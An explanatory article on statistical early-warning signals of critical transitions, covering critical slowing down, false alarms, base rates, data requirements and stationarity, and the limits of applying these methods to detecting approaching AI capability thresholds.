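# False alarms, hindsight selection and sparse data in detecting approaching AI thresholds

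## What a statistical early warning is and the ways it can be wrong

An early-warning signal is a statistical pattern that, in theory, appears in a system's data before a critical transition, which is an abrupt, hard-to-reverse shift from one stable state to another. Ecologists have looked for such patterns before fishery collapses and desertification, climate scientists before the ends of ice ages, and medical researchers before epileptic seizures. Detecting them should require only a record of the system's past fluctuations, without a detailed model, because a few simple statistics ought to rise as the threshold gets near, whatever the system is made of.

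Research on early warning signals took its present form in 2009, when the ecologist Marten Scheffer and nine co-authors published a review in *Nature* called "Early-warning signals for critical transitions". One of the nine adapted it as a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011). Physicists had long known that magnets respond sluggishly near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, and the ecologist Christian Wissel applied the idea to living systems in 1984, according to the history in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026). The 2009 review added the claim that the same signals should precede abrupt shifts in systems as different as lakes, climates, brains and markets. It also warned, in its closing pages, that the signals could appear when no shift was approaching and could fail to appear before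 a real one.

A shallow lake is the standard example of a critical transition. In the clear state, plants on the lake bed hold the sediment in place and affect how nutrients cycle, which keeps the water clear, and clear water helps the plants grow. Nutrients can build up for years while the lake looks much the same. Past a certain load, the plants can no longer maintain the conditions they need. They die back, loose sediment clouds the water, algae bloom, and the murk stops the plants from returning. Because the murky state has feedbacks of its own, the water clears again only if the nutrient load falls to a second threshold, lower than the one at which the lake collapsed. The gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis, and it is why people would rather have a warning before the collapse than have to restore the lake afterwards.

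Dakos pictures the lake's state as a ball resting in a valley, with the murky state as a second valley over the hill. Rising nutrients make the first valley narrower and shallower. The ball may hardly have moved, but it rolls back more slowly after a nudge than before.

### Why recovery slows

The mathematics of the vanishing valley is short. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour, such as the loss of a stable state, when some condition passes a critical value. The kind that matters most here is the saddle-node bifurcation, also called a fold. Close to the threshold, a change of variables turns any system with such a bifurcation into the same equation, its normal form, which Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, write as

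dx/dt = r − x²

Here x is the state of the system, such as the clarity of the lake's water, and r is the slowly changing condition, which represents the remaining distance to the threshold at r = 0. In the lake, r falls as nutrients rise.

While r is positive, x stops changing at two values, √r and −√r. If x is a little above √r, x² is larger than r and x falls, and if x is a little below √r, it rises. So √r is a stable state, the bottom of the valley. The other value, −√r, is the hilltop. If x starts anywhere below it, x keeps falling and the system collapses. As r shrinks, the two values move closer together until they meet at r = 0. When r is negative, there is no value at which x stops changing.

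To find how fast the system recovers, set x = √r + u, where u is a small disturbance. Substituting gives du/dt = −2√r·u − u². Because u is small, the u² term is negligible, and the disturbance decays exponentially at the rate 2√r. This rate falls from 2 at r = 1 to 0.2 at r = 0.01, and reaches zero at r = 0. The slowing of recovery as r approaches zero is called critical slowing down.

Because the recovery rate depends on the square root of the distance r, r must shrink by three quarters before the rate halves. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) describes the same relationship over time. If the condition changes steadily, the square of the recovery rate falls to zero in a straight line, so the rate itself drops most steeply at the end. Scheffer and co-authors were fairly hopeful, citing models in which slowing begins far from the threshold. But *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or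 Amplify* (2026) analyzes three simple systems with more than one variable and finds that the usual indicators may emerge only very close to the threshold.

### From slow recovery to an alarm

An experimenter could measure recovery directly by giving the system small pushes and timing its return, but this is impossible with an ocean current and rarely possible with a lake. However, weather, births, deaths and other random events push real systems all the time, and slow recovery changes the resulting fluctuations in two ways. Each disturbance is still fading when the next arrives, so the deviations accumulate and the variance grows. Each observation also retains much of the previous one's deviation, which raises the lag-1 autocorrelation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely each observation resembles the one before it.

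Both effects have exact formulas when the disturbances are small. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, use them on the system of Atlantic currents that carries heat northwards. If α is the recovery rate, σ the strength of the random shocks and Δt the time between observations, the variance is σ²/(2α) and the lag-1 autocorrelation is e^(−αΔt). Putting in α = 2√r, with σ and Δt both set to 1, gives these values on the way to the threshold:

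| Distance to threshold, r | Recovery rate, 2√r | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.82 |

Real systems seldom reach the last row of such a table, because as the valley flattens, an ordinary shock becomes enough to push the system over the hill before r reaches zero.

The variance depends on σ as well as on α, so stronger shocks raise it and can cause a false alarm even when the system is as stable as before. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes point out that a more variable climate would have this effect on many ecological records, and that a change of measuring instrument can distort both variance and autocorrelation. Autocorrelation has no σ in its formula, and Dakos found it the more robust of the two. But the formula assumes that successive shocks are unrelated.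 When they are correlated and their character drifts over time, they can produce spurious slowing, which *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) treats as the sharpest available test of any theory of early warning.

Variance takes many observations to estimate, so an analyst with a single record cannot measure it at one moment. Analysts usually use a moving window instead, and Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, give a worked example using autocorrelation. They simulated a plant population under grazing and raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps. The population collapsed at about step 970, so they kept the 970 observations before that. They subtracted a smoothed version of the series to remove the slow decline and leave the fluctuations. Then they computed the autocorrelation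 of the first 485 observations, moved the window along by one step, and repeated this until the end of the record. This produced a second series showing how the autocorrelation had changed.

The last step is to check whether that second series rises. The usual measure is Kendall's tau (τ), a rank correlation. To calculate it, the analyst counts the pairs of points in which the later value is higher, subtracts the pairs in which it is lower, and divides by the total number of pairs. The series 0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 has six pairs, five rising and one falling, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The value ranges from −1 for a series that always falls to 1 for one that always rises. In the grazing simulation, Dakos and colleagues got a τ of 0.94 for autocorrelation, and 0.91 without the smoothing step. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, rose too. To turn τ into an alarm, the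 analyst picks a level and treats any value above it as a warning.

Neighbouring windows share all but one of their observations, so the indicator changes smoothly and can drift upwards for a long stretch by chance. In a simulation by Boettiger and Hastings, autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.7 even though the system's conditions never changed. The standard significance test for τ doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes independent observations and overlapping windows are not independent. A τ of 0.7, or even 0.9, is therefore weak evidence of an approaching threshold until one knows how often stable systems reach it.

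### How often an alarm is right

An alarm's detection rate is the share of systems approaching a threshold in which the signal fires. Its false alarm rate is the share of systems not approaching a threshold in which the signal fires. Both rates fall as the alarm level rises. A level low enough to catch nearly every approaching transition also produces false alarms in many stable systems, while a level high enough to eliminate false alarms misses most transitions.

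A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the alarm level varies. Boettiger and Hastings build theirs by simulating many stable systems and many approaching a threshold, computing the indicator in each, and varying the alarm level across both sets of results. If the two sets barely overlap, the curve rises steeply towards the corner where detection is complete and there are no false alarms. If they coincide, the curve is the diagonal and the alarm is no better than chance. The area under the curve summarises this in one number, which is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for a useless one (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013, *Early warning signals*).

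The curve does not determine which point on it to use. Ordinary significance testing fixes the false alarm rate at 5% and accepts whatever detection rate results. Boettiger and Hastings object that this amounts to preferring a missed catastrophe to a false alarm.

Even a good position on the curve does not settle what somebody facing an alarm wants to know, which is the chance that this alarm is right. That depends also on the base rate, meaning how common approaching thresholds are among all the cases under watch. With b for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

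chance that an alarm is right = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

Suppose that 5% of monitored systems are approaching a threshold, and that an alarm goes off for 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 are approaching a threshold, and 40 of them trigger the alarm. So do 95 of the other 950. That makes 135 alarms, of which 40, or about 30%, are correct. If half the systems were approaching a threshold, 89% of alarms would be correct, and if 1% were, about 7% would be. In the 5% case, the absence of an alarm is more reliable than an alarm, since only 10 of the 865 systems without one are approaching a threshold.

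People easily mistake a low false alarm rate for a low chance that a particular alarm is false. In court, this mistake is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) illustrates it with a California trial in which a mathematics instructor put the chance that a random person would fit the culprit's description at less than one in 12 million. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Even if any one innocent person is very unlikely to fit the description, a large city may contain several who do.

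For a lake district, someone could at least estimate the base rate by counting past collapses. When there are no similar systems to count, the base rate is close to a guess, and the answer depends on that guess.

### When slowing and abrupt change come apart

All of this assumes that the system is losing stability gradually, through something like a saddle-node bifurcation. Some abrupt changes happen without any slowing beforehand, such as when a sudden outside shock hits a stable system. Even a saddle-node bifurcation can occur without a warning in the data. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows that in some fairly simple ecological models, the most common indicators do not respond before a collapse.

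Variance and autocorrelation can also rise when there is no threshold. In a grazing model described by Boettiger and colleagues, the population declines smoothly while both indicators climb much as they would before a collapse. In other models, both indicators fall as a transition approaches, because worsening conditions narrow the valley instead of flattening it, which steepens its walls and speeds up recovery. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that an analyst who does not know the mechanism cannot even be sure which direction of trend to worry about. Boettiger and colleagues treat evidence of a saddle-node mechanism as a precondition for using slowing as a warning.

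That precondition is important for artificial intelligence, where "threshold" has at least three meanings. It can mean a change of pace, when progress on some measure shifts from one rate to another. It can mean an abrupt ability, when a new model does well at a task on which its predecessors almost completely failed. Or it can mean a danger level, a degree of capability that a developer or government has designated as hazardous, such as the ability to give real help to a novice who wants to build a biological weapon.

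The theory of slowing down fits some of these better than others. A danger level is a line that people draw on a scale. A steady trend can cross it without any loss of stability, so there is no reason to expect variance or autocorrelation to rise beforehand. A change of pace is a bend in a trend. To apply the theory to it, one would first have to define the stable state and what counts as recovering to it, and neither is obvious for something that keeps growing. An abrupt ability most resembles the lake, but abruptness alone doesn't show that a critical transition took place. As the shock-driven cases show, a jump can happen without a gradual loss of stability beforehand.

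Critics of early-warning signals have three complaints that apply even in ecology and climate science, the fields the theory suits best. The first is hindsight selection, meaning that researchers validated the signals mostly on systems they chose because they knew a transition had happened. The second is that the signals often appear in stable systems. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals but never undergo a critical transition. The third is that the method needs long, nearly stationary records, in which the mean, variance and autocorrelation change only because the system is approaching the threshold.

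## How many observations a warning needs, and why they must be stationary

A rise in autocorrelation or variance is visible only if it is larger than the error in measuring it. For autocorrelation, two formulas are enough to work out how much data that takes. They apply to a first-order autoregressive series, the simplest model of a stable system that random shocks keep disturbing:

xₜ = μ + φ(xₜ₋₁ − μ) + wₜ

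Each observation xₜ equals the long-run mean μ, plus a fraction φ of the previous observation's deviation from that mean, plus a new random shock wₜ. The fraction φ is the lag-1 autocorrelation, and it approaches 1 as recovery slows.

### Sampling error and bias

Estimates of φ from different stretches of the same series vary, with a standard error (the typical size of the scatter) of about √((1 − φ²)/n) for n observations, according to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen. The estimates are also too low on average, with a bias of about −(1 + 3φ)/n, according to *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue, 2020). This bias arises because the analyst does not know μ and has to use the average of the same few points instead. A short stretch of a persistent series may lie entirely on one side of μ, so it looks less persistent than it is when measured from its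 own average.

Suppose φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and an analyst estimates it in two separate windows of n points, one before the rise and one after. The squared standard errors add up to (0.75 + 0.36)/n, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.11/n). A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm when the measured difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. To catch 80% of real rises, the true difference must be 0.842 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.487 standard errors in total. Solving 0.3 = 2.487 × √(1.11/n) gives about 76 points in each window.

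The table shows how the detection rate of such a test, called its power, changes with the number of points. The last column leaves out the bias, and including it would raise the required number of points from 76 to about 82.

| Points in each window | Standard error of the difference | Average measured rise (true rise 0.30) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 17% |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 26% |
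| 25 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 41% |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 64% |
| 76 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 89% |

With six points in each window, which is nearer to what successive AI models could supply, the test misses about five out of six real rises. The bias also halves the difference between the windows, lowering the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.08 in the earlier one and from 0.8 to 0.23 in the later one. With the bias included, power drops to about 10%, only twice the false-alarm rate.

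Both formulas are approximations for long series, so they are less reliable at n = 6. The power calculation also assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically, which is doubtful for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The 17% is therefore a rough guide. The size of the bias is less uncertain. *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series* (Krone, Albers and Timmerman, 2015) cites simulations of six-point series with a true φ of 0.9, in which the most common estimator was 0.73 too low on average. That estimator is slightly more biased than the one above, and its approximate formula predicts 0.77.

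Correcting the bias is possible, but it adds scatter. Sørbye and colleagues simulated many short series to learn how estimates relate to true values, then used that relationship to adjust new estimates. For series of 15 points, this cut the average bias from −0.080 to almost zero but raised the variance of the estimates from 0.055 to 0.084, so the typical overall error grew slightly, from 0.263 to 0.286. With 30 points, the extra error was negligible. At 15 points, the method also turns raw estimates above 0.5 into values close to 1, so an analyst looking for critical slowing down could mistake a moderately persistent system for one near a transition.

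Krone and colleagues also ran their own simulations of how well estimators can show that φ differs from zero, which is easier than detecting a change. With 10 points, none of their estimators reached 80% power for any positive φ up to 0.9. Reaching 80% power required a φ of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with 25 points, depending on the estimator, and at least 0.3 with 100 points.

A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is also large, and an early warning should ideally come sooner. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.65 with the same error rates takes about 365 points in each window.

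Sampling more often only modestly reduces how long each window must last. Halving the interval between observations doubles the number of points, but neighbouring points are more alike, so the two values of φ rise to 0.71 and 0.89. Each window then has to last about 62 of the original intervals instead of 76. Even with continuous recording, it would have to last about 51. The gain is limited because detection depends on how many times the system has been disturbed and has recovered, and only a longer record increases that number.

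### Variance has the same problem

The variance of a first-order autoregressive series is the variance of its shocks divided by 1 − φ². If the shock added at each observation keeps a variance of 1, the variance of the series roughly doubles, from 1.33 to 2.78, as φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the system instead recovers continuously between observations, as in the formulas for the lake, the variance about triples.

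Autocorrelation makes a doubling of variance harder to detect, because each observation partly repeats the last. For estimating variance, n autocorrelated observations are equivalent to only n(1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²) independent ones, which is 60% of n at φ = 0.5 and 22% at φ = 0.8. A window of 76 points is therefore equivalent to about 46 independent points before φ rises and 17 after. An analyst comparing the logarithms of the two variances would need about 140 points in each window to detect the doubling with 80% power, or about 60 to detect the tripling.

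Very short windows hide the rise in variance almost completely. *A few properties of sample variance* (2018) derives the average sample variance of an autoregressive series and shows that autocorrelation biases it, again because the points cluster around their own average. In the worked example with six points per window, the true variance doubles, but the average sample variance rises only from 0.98 to 1.07.

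Which indicator needs less data therefore depends on the system. Using monthly sea temperatures from the North Atlantic, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculate that when a 50-year window is long enough to detect the rise in variance, detecting the rise in autocorrelation takes a window of about 75 years. In the simulated grazing collapse of Dakos and colleagues, autocorrelation did better. They compared the trends before the collapse with those in 1,000 simulated series that had similar correlations but no approaching transition. The rise in autocorrelation was very unlikely to arise by chance (P ≤ 0.001). With their chosen settings, the rise in standard deviation missed the usual 5% cut-off (P = 0.073), even though the system was certain to collapse.

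### The conflict over stationarity

The calculation of 76 points assumed that φ was 0.5 throughout the earlier window and 0.8 throughout the later one. In a system that is gradually losing stability, φ is never constant. Boettiger and Hastings regard this as a basic difficulty. Strictly, the variance at a given moment is a property of many copies of a system, such as a hundred identical lakes. An analyst with one lake averages over time instead, which is valid only if the lake's statistics stay the same during the window, even though the hypothesis being tested is that they are changing.

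The usual defence of treating observations within a window as stationary is that the underlying conditions change slowly. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, the random disturbances must fluctuate much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than the underlying conditions change. If recovery is fast enough relative to the change in conditions, a window can contain many recoveries while conditions barely change.

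When it isn't wide enough, the choice of window becomes a trade-off, because shorter windows at the two ends of the record blur the change less but contain fewer points. In the worked example, if φ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 over the whole record, its average is about 0.58 in the first half and 0.73 in the second. Averaging therefore hides half of the rise, and detecting what remains takes more than 300 points in each half. The best compromise is to compare the first third with the last third, which takes about 175 points in each and a record of about 525. The gradual change thus needs more than three times as much data as the sudden one, which took 152 points in total.

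Published advice accepts the trade-off. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems*, describes the window length as a compromise between statistical accuracy and approximate stationarity. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends trying a reasonable range of lengths to see whether the signal persists. That is a sensible check on arbitrary choices, but it adds no new evidence, because every window length draws on the same record and the same chance fluctuations.

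As the system nears the threshold, the indicators move further from their old values, so a shorter window could reveal the difference, but slower recovery leaves fewer independent points in it. A random disturbance also becomes more likely to push the system over early. In the Atlantic model of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, a 50-year window can detect rising variance only from roughly 60 years before the threshold. By about 20 years before it, the average wait for a random jump is shorter than the window. The useful period is therefore about 40 years, which is less than the length of the window.

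Simulated collapses of the same Atlantic currents show that a warning can require centuries of data. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, got up to 250 years of warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* looked at various 300-year periods before a collapse in another simulation and found no consistent rise in variance and autocorrelation. Direct, continuous measurements of the real currents began in 2004.

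### Trends, gaps and interpolation

Few records are ready for analysis as they stand, and the preparation can create or destroy the signal.

A trend in the mean is the most common problem. Pure noise has an autocorrelation of zero, but if its mean drifts by about 3.5 standard deviations over a long window, its autocorrelation rises to about 0.5, because neighbouring points tend to fall on the same side of the window's average. If the drift speeds up, autocorrelation rises from window to window even though the system isn't losing stability. Analysts therefore subtract a trend first, but a trend curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations the warning depends on. Dakos and colleagues varied the smoothing in their grazing simulation and found that very flexible curves could even make the standard deviation appear to fall as the collapse approached. Seasonal cycles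 also need removing, because they add strong autocorrelation.

Uneven gaps between observations are harder to deal with, because lag-1 autocorrelation has a clear meaning only when the intervals are equal. *Discrete- vs. Continuous-Time Modeling of Unequally Spaced Experience Sampling Method Data* gives an example from psychology, where researchers prompt people to report on themselves at uneven times. For one person's 53 observations, φ was 0.19 when the model ignored the uneven spacing, 0.10 when it approximated the gaps with missing values, and 0.05 when it used the exact times. The model that uses exact times is the most faithful, but its estimate is probably biased downwards because the series is so short.

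Another solution is to fill the gaps by interpolation, but Boettiger and Hastings warn that this introduces artificial autocorrelation. For example, inserting the average between each pair of consecutive observations in pure noise raises the lag-1 autocorrelation from zero to 0.67. This would not produce a trend if the interpolation were even along the whole record, but many records have more gaps in some periods than in others. If the gaps become more frequent towards the end, interpolation makes autocorrelation rise. Dakos and colleagues suggest checking that the density of interpolated points stays constant, or dropping points to get a regular but shorter series.

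Changes in method during the record cause similar trouble. Lehnertz, who works on epilepsy, advises keeping the recording settings constant and not retuning the analysis for each window, because the resulting trend might reflect the tuning. Even when the method stays constant, the power of autocorrelation to detect a shift can depend on how the analyst aggregates, detrends and filters the data (Boettiger and colleagues).

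### When the noise itself becomes more correlated

Every calculation so far has treated successive shocks as unrelated. Real disturbances often persist: a warm month tends to follow a warm month. If the correlation between successive shocks is ρ, the lag-1 autocorrelation of the system is no longer φ but

(φ + ρ) / (1 + φρ)

This follows from formulas in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise* (Boettner and Boers, 2022). Swapping φ and ρ leaves the autocorrelation unchanged, so autocorrelation alone cannot show whether the system is recovering more slowly or the weather has become more persistent. If φ stays at 0.5 while ρ goes from 0 to 0.5, the system's autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the same rise as in the worked example, and its variance slightly more than doubles. Requiring both indicators to rise before giving an alarm, a common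 safeguard, would not prevent a false alarm here.

Boettner and Boers tested this on a simple system that has no threshold, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.6 during each simulation. With uncorrelated noise, false alarms occurred at the rate set by the chosen significance level. With increasingly correlated noise, the false alarm rate of variance and autocorrelation approached 100%. Their series had 10,000 or 100,000 points, and the longer ones gave more false alarms because more data made the change in the noise easier to detect. A longer record reduces sampling error but worsens the effect of a wrong assumption about the noise.

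Boettner and Boers respond with an indicator that estimates φ separately from ρ. The analyst fits the usual autoregressive model, measures the correlation left over in its errors, and uses the two results to solve for both quantities. In the same tests, the adjusted indicator gave no more false alarms than it should, but it missed slightly more transitions than the standard indicators in a system that did have a threshold. Because the formula is symmetric, the calculation produces two numbers without showing which is φ. To tell them apart, the analyst must already know whether the system or the noise is more persistent. Boettner and Boers therefore recommend choosing the method based on what is known about the noise.

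Persistent noise is a handicap even when its statistical properties stay constant. In the models of *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, it makes variance rise faster as the threshold approaches, but it also makes the observations more alike, so the analyst needs larger windows. The slower rise under uncorrelated noise may therefore still be easier to detect.

### Published minimums, and a method that uses variance alone

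There is no standard minimum number of observations. Krone and colleagues cite a long-standing textbook recommendation of at least 50 for estimating autocorrelation, and advise at least 50 in each moving window, especially when the changes over time are small. In the worked example, 50 points per window gives a power of 64%, so 50 is better treated as a minimum than as a target. Dakos and colleagues require more than 100 points for detrended fluctuation analysis, a related indicator that measures correlations over a range of time lags. *From trends to optimized forecasts* adds that systems with several interacting variables need much more data, because the analyst has to estimate a set of recovery rates.

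Near a saddle-node bifurcation, variance should rise ever more steeply. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) presents a method called TIPMOC that fits both such a curve and a straight line to the variances measured so far, and repeats the comparison as new ones arrive. It gives an alarm when the curve fits much better than the line three times in a row, and forecasts the threshold at the point where the fitted curve goes to infinity.

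In simulations of several systems approaching a threshold, TIPMOC detected the approach in 93 to 100 runs out of 100. It gave no false alarms in 100 runs of each of two systems that had no threshold. In one of these, Kendall's tau averaged 0.87, higher than in any of the systems approaching a threshold, so an alarm based on tau would have done badly. The test was fairly easy, however, because the variance in that system rose in a straight line, which is the alternative that TIPMOC tests against. A variance that curved upwards for some unrelated reason would be harder to rule out. TIPMOC's forecasts of where the threshold lay were much less reliable than its alarms. Depending on the system and the noise, between 21% and 91% fell within Masuda's tolerance, a tenth of the distance from the starting conditions to the threshold.

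TIPMOC is unsuited to short records, though it may need fewer observations than other methods in the field. Masuda used 100 observations at each of up to 50 successive conditions, and the first comparison requires eight conditions, or 800 observations. Other methods Masuda lists used between 250 and 2,000 per condition. The simulations also avoid the conflict over stationarity by holding conditions constant while collecting each batch, which nobody can do with a climate or a fishery. Masuda did not apply the method to field data, explaining that there is still limited experimental evidence that variance surges near real thresholds as predicted.

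## False alarms in simulated systems that are not approaching any threshold

Counting false alarms requires knowing which systems were approaching a threshold. This is often disputed for a lake or an ocean current, but in a simulation the programmer decides it. Boettiger and Hastings used simulations to measure error rates in 2012, when papers on early warning rarely reported them, and found that the rates were high.

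### Two models fitted to three records

The analysis used three records. The shortest has 16 counts of water fleas in a laboratory culture that experimenters were pushing towards a crash. Another has 40 observations of a simulated population in which individuals are born and die at random while the environment becomes steadily more toxic. The longest has 121 measurements of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that tracks past temperature, from an Antarctic ice core.

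To each record they fitted two models. In the stable model, the recovery rate never changes. In the deteriorating model, the distance to the threshold, r, shrinks at a constant speed m, so recovery slows as it does in the lake. Setting m to zero gives a stable system. The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the whole record, which is the product of the probabilities of each observation given the one before it and the time between them. Boettiger and Hastings compare the two models by their deviance:

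δ = 2 × (log-likelihood of deteriorating model − log-likelihood of stable model)

The deviance, δ, was 5.1 for the simulated population, 6.0 for the water fleas and 83.9 for the ice core. Under the Akaike information criterion, a popular rule for choosing between models, δ only has to exceed 2 when one model has one extra parameter, so all three systems would be classed as deteriorating. But the rule does not show how often a stable system would reach 5.1 by chance.

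To find out, they simulated 500 series from the fitted stable model and 500 from the fitted deteriorating model, refitted both models to all 1,000, and calculated δ each time. The two sets of δ give a ROC curve. They did the same with Kendall's tau for variance, using moving windows half as long as the record. With the alarm level set to allow 5% false alarms, the two methods caught these shares of the approaching transitions:

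| Record | Observations | Caught by rising variance | Caught by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

With the alarm level lowered until it caught 90% of approaching transitions, these were the false alarm rates:

| Record | False alarms, rising variance | False alarms, likelihood |
|---|---|---|
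| Simulated population | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 93% | 0% |

Rising variance was close to useless as a warning sign for the water fleas and the ice core. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of systems would also catch 5% of the transitions. If 5% of monitored systems were approaching a threshold, a variance alarm with the ice-core error rates would raise the chance that a flagged system was one of them from 5% to 5.4%.

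The likelihood method did better than tau in every comparison but one, the simulated population at 90% detection, where it gave 55% false alarms against tau's 49%. With 500 series per model, a gap of that size could be sampling noise. A real gap is also possible in theory, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma makes a likelihood comparison the most powerful test only when both models' parameters are known in advance, and Boettiger and Hastings had to estimate them from the data. The likelihood method generally does better because it uses the size of every step in the record and any drift in the average level, whereas tau uses only the rank order of the window variances.

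These percentages all assume that the fitted models are true. The 100% for the ice core means that 121 observations are enough to tell two particular equations apart, but it is not evidence that the ancient climate passed through a saddle-node bifurcation. Boettiger and Hastings call their analysis a "best-case scenario" because a system that follows neither model, such as one that jumps in a chance transition, could produce any error rate.

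### Why the usual test for tau fails

The stable simulation in which autocorrelation rose with a tau of 0.7 would easily have passed the standard significance test. A 40-point record with a 20-point window gives 21 window values. If those values were independent, tau would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Anything above 0.26 would be significant at the 5% level, and fewer than one stable system in 100,000 would reach 0.7.

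But the 21 windows cover only 40 observations, and the first and last windows are the only two that share no observations. In effect the analyst has two separate measurements of autocorrelation, and in a stable system the later one is higher about half the time. Boettiger and Hastings found that the tau values of their stable series spread evenly across the range instead of clustering around zero. If that spread runs from −1 to 1, about 37% of stable systems exceed the 0.26 cut-off, rather than the intended 5%.

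Sampling the same period more finely makes the test worse. With 1,000 observations and a half-length window, the cut-off for tau drops to about 0.05 because the test treats the 501 window values as independent. Only two windows fit in the series without overlapping, as before, so if tau varies as widely as it did, nearly half of all stable systems exceed the cut-off and trigger a false alarm.

It is better to compare the record with surrogates, which are artificial series with similar correlations but no approaching threshold, than with shuffled observations, because shuffling destroys the autocorrelation that causes the false alarms. Dakos and colleagues used surrogates for their grazing simulation. *From trends to optimized forecasts* describes one way to make them, which is to split the record into waves of different frequencies, keep the strength of each wave, and shift the waves against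 each other at random. The choice of surrogate matters, and for records with gaps, series simulated from a fitted autoregressive model may be a fairer comparison.

Good surrogates are the defenders' best answer to the complaint about tau, because they bring the false alarm rate down to whatever level the analyst chooses. But they can't make the signal stronger. In the first table above, Boettiger and Hastings had set the false alarm rate correctly at 5%, and rising variance still missed at least three quarters of the transitions.

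### Trends that imitate a loss of stability

The false alarms described so far arose by chance. Jäger and Füllsack looked for systems in which the signals appear every time. They took growing and declining versions of six smooth curves (linear, quadratic, exponential, logarithmic, trigonometric and logistic), none of which can have a critical transition. They added random noise, either constant in size or proportional to the curve's value, and calculated the indicators in moving windows of 500 points along series of 10,000. In 11 of the 24 combinations in their tables (their text counts 22), standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose clearly and stayed high to the end.

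When the noise was constant in size, the false signals came from a mean that drifted faster and faster. Seven of the 12 curves get steeper for all or nearly all of the run, and exactly those seven gave the false signal. The quadratic curve, for example, rises from 0 to 1. It is almost flat in the first window but climbs by about 0.1 in the last, about ten times the noise's standard deviation of 0.01. By a short calculation, the standard deviation within the window roughly triples, and autocorrelation rises from near zero to about 0.9. Exponential growth has the same effect, so raw data on something that is growing exponentially can look like data from a system about to collapse.

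Jäger and Füllsack then ran the same test on the record of global surface temperature, which looks roughly quadratic. Both indicators rose, but they stopped rising when a moving average was subtracted from the record. In the simulated systems, every detrending method they tried removed all the false signals, while rescaling the data removed none.

In Jäger and Füllsack's simulations, the signals "always" appear only if the analyst skips detrending, a step that most published studies include. But these simulations were an easy test of detrending. Each consisted of a smooth curve plus unrelated noise, so removing the curve left only noise. Boettiger and Hastings's stable series had no trend to remove, and they set off alarms anyway. Jäger and Füllsack also ask whether detrending might delete some genuine signals. They doubt that anyone can tell from the literature, because researchers rarely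 publish studies in which they found no signal.

### Real slowing before a gradual change

Sometimes recovery really is slowing, but the change that follows is gradual and easy to reverse. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues made this point in a 2013 paper, *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*. Marten Scheffer, a proponent of early warning signals, co-wrote it.

The simplest case is the transcritical bifurcation, in which two states exchange stability and neither disappears. Its normal form is

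dx/dt = rx − x²

While r is positive, the stable state is x = r. Substituting x = r + u gives du/dt = −ru − u², so a small disturbance decays at the rate r, and recovery slows as r approaches zero. The stable state also falls smoothly to zero. If conditions improve and r becomes positive again, the state can return along the same path, with no hysteresis.

Variance and autocorrelation depend on the recovery rate, not on what lies beyond the threshold. With the same shocks and sampling interval as in the lake example, a recovery rate of 0.2 gives a variance of 2.5 and an autocorrelation of 0.82 in both systems. Only the way the recovery rate falls over time can distinguish them. If conditions change steadily, it falls in a straight line before a transcritical bifurcation and ever more steeply before a saddle-node bifurcation. An analyst who can barely detect the decline is unlikely to be able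 to tell whether it is steady or accelerating.

Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on what the analyst was warning about. Stability was declining, but a manager who closed a fishery because the alarm led them to expect an abrupt, hard-to-reverse collapse would still have been misled. Grohganz, Bury and colleagues (2026), in *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection*, consider transcritical bifurcations relatively rare in nature, though the onset of an epidemic is one.

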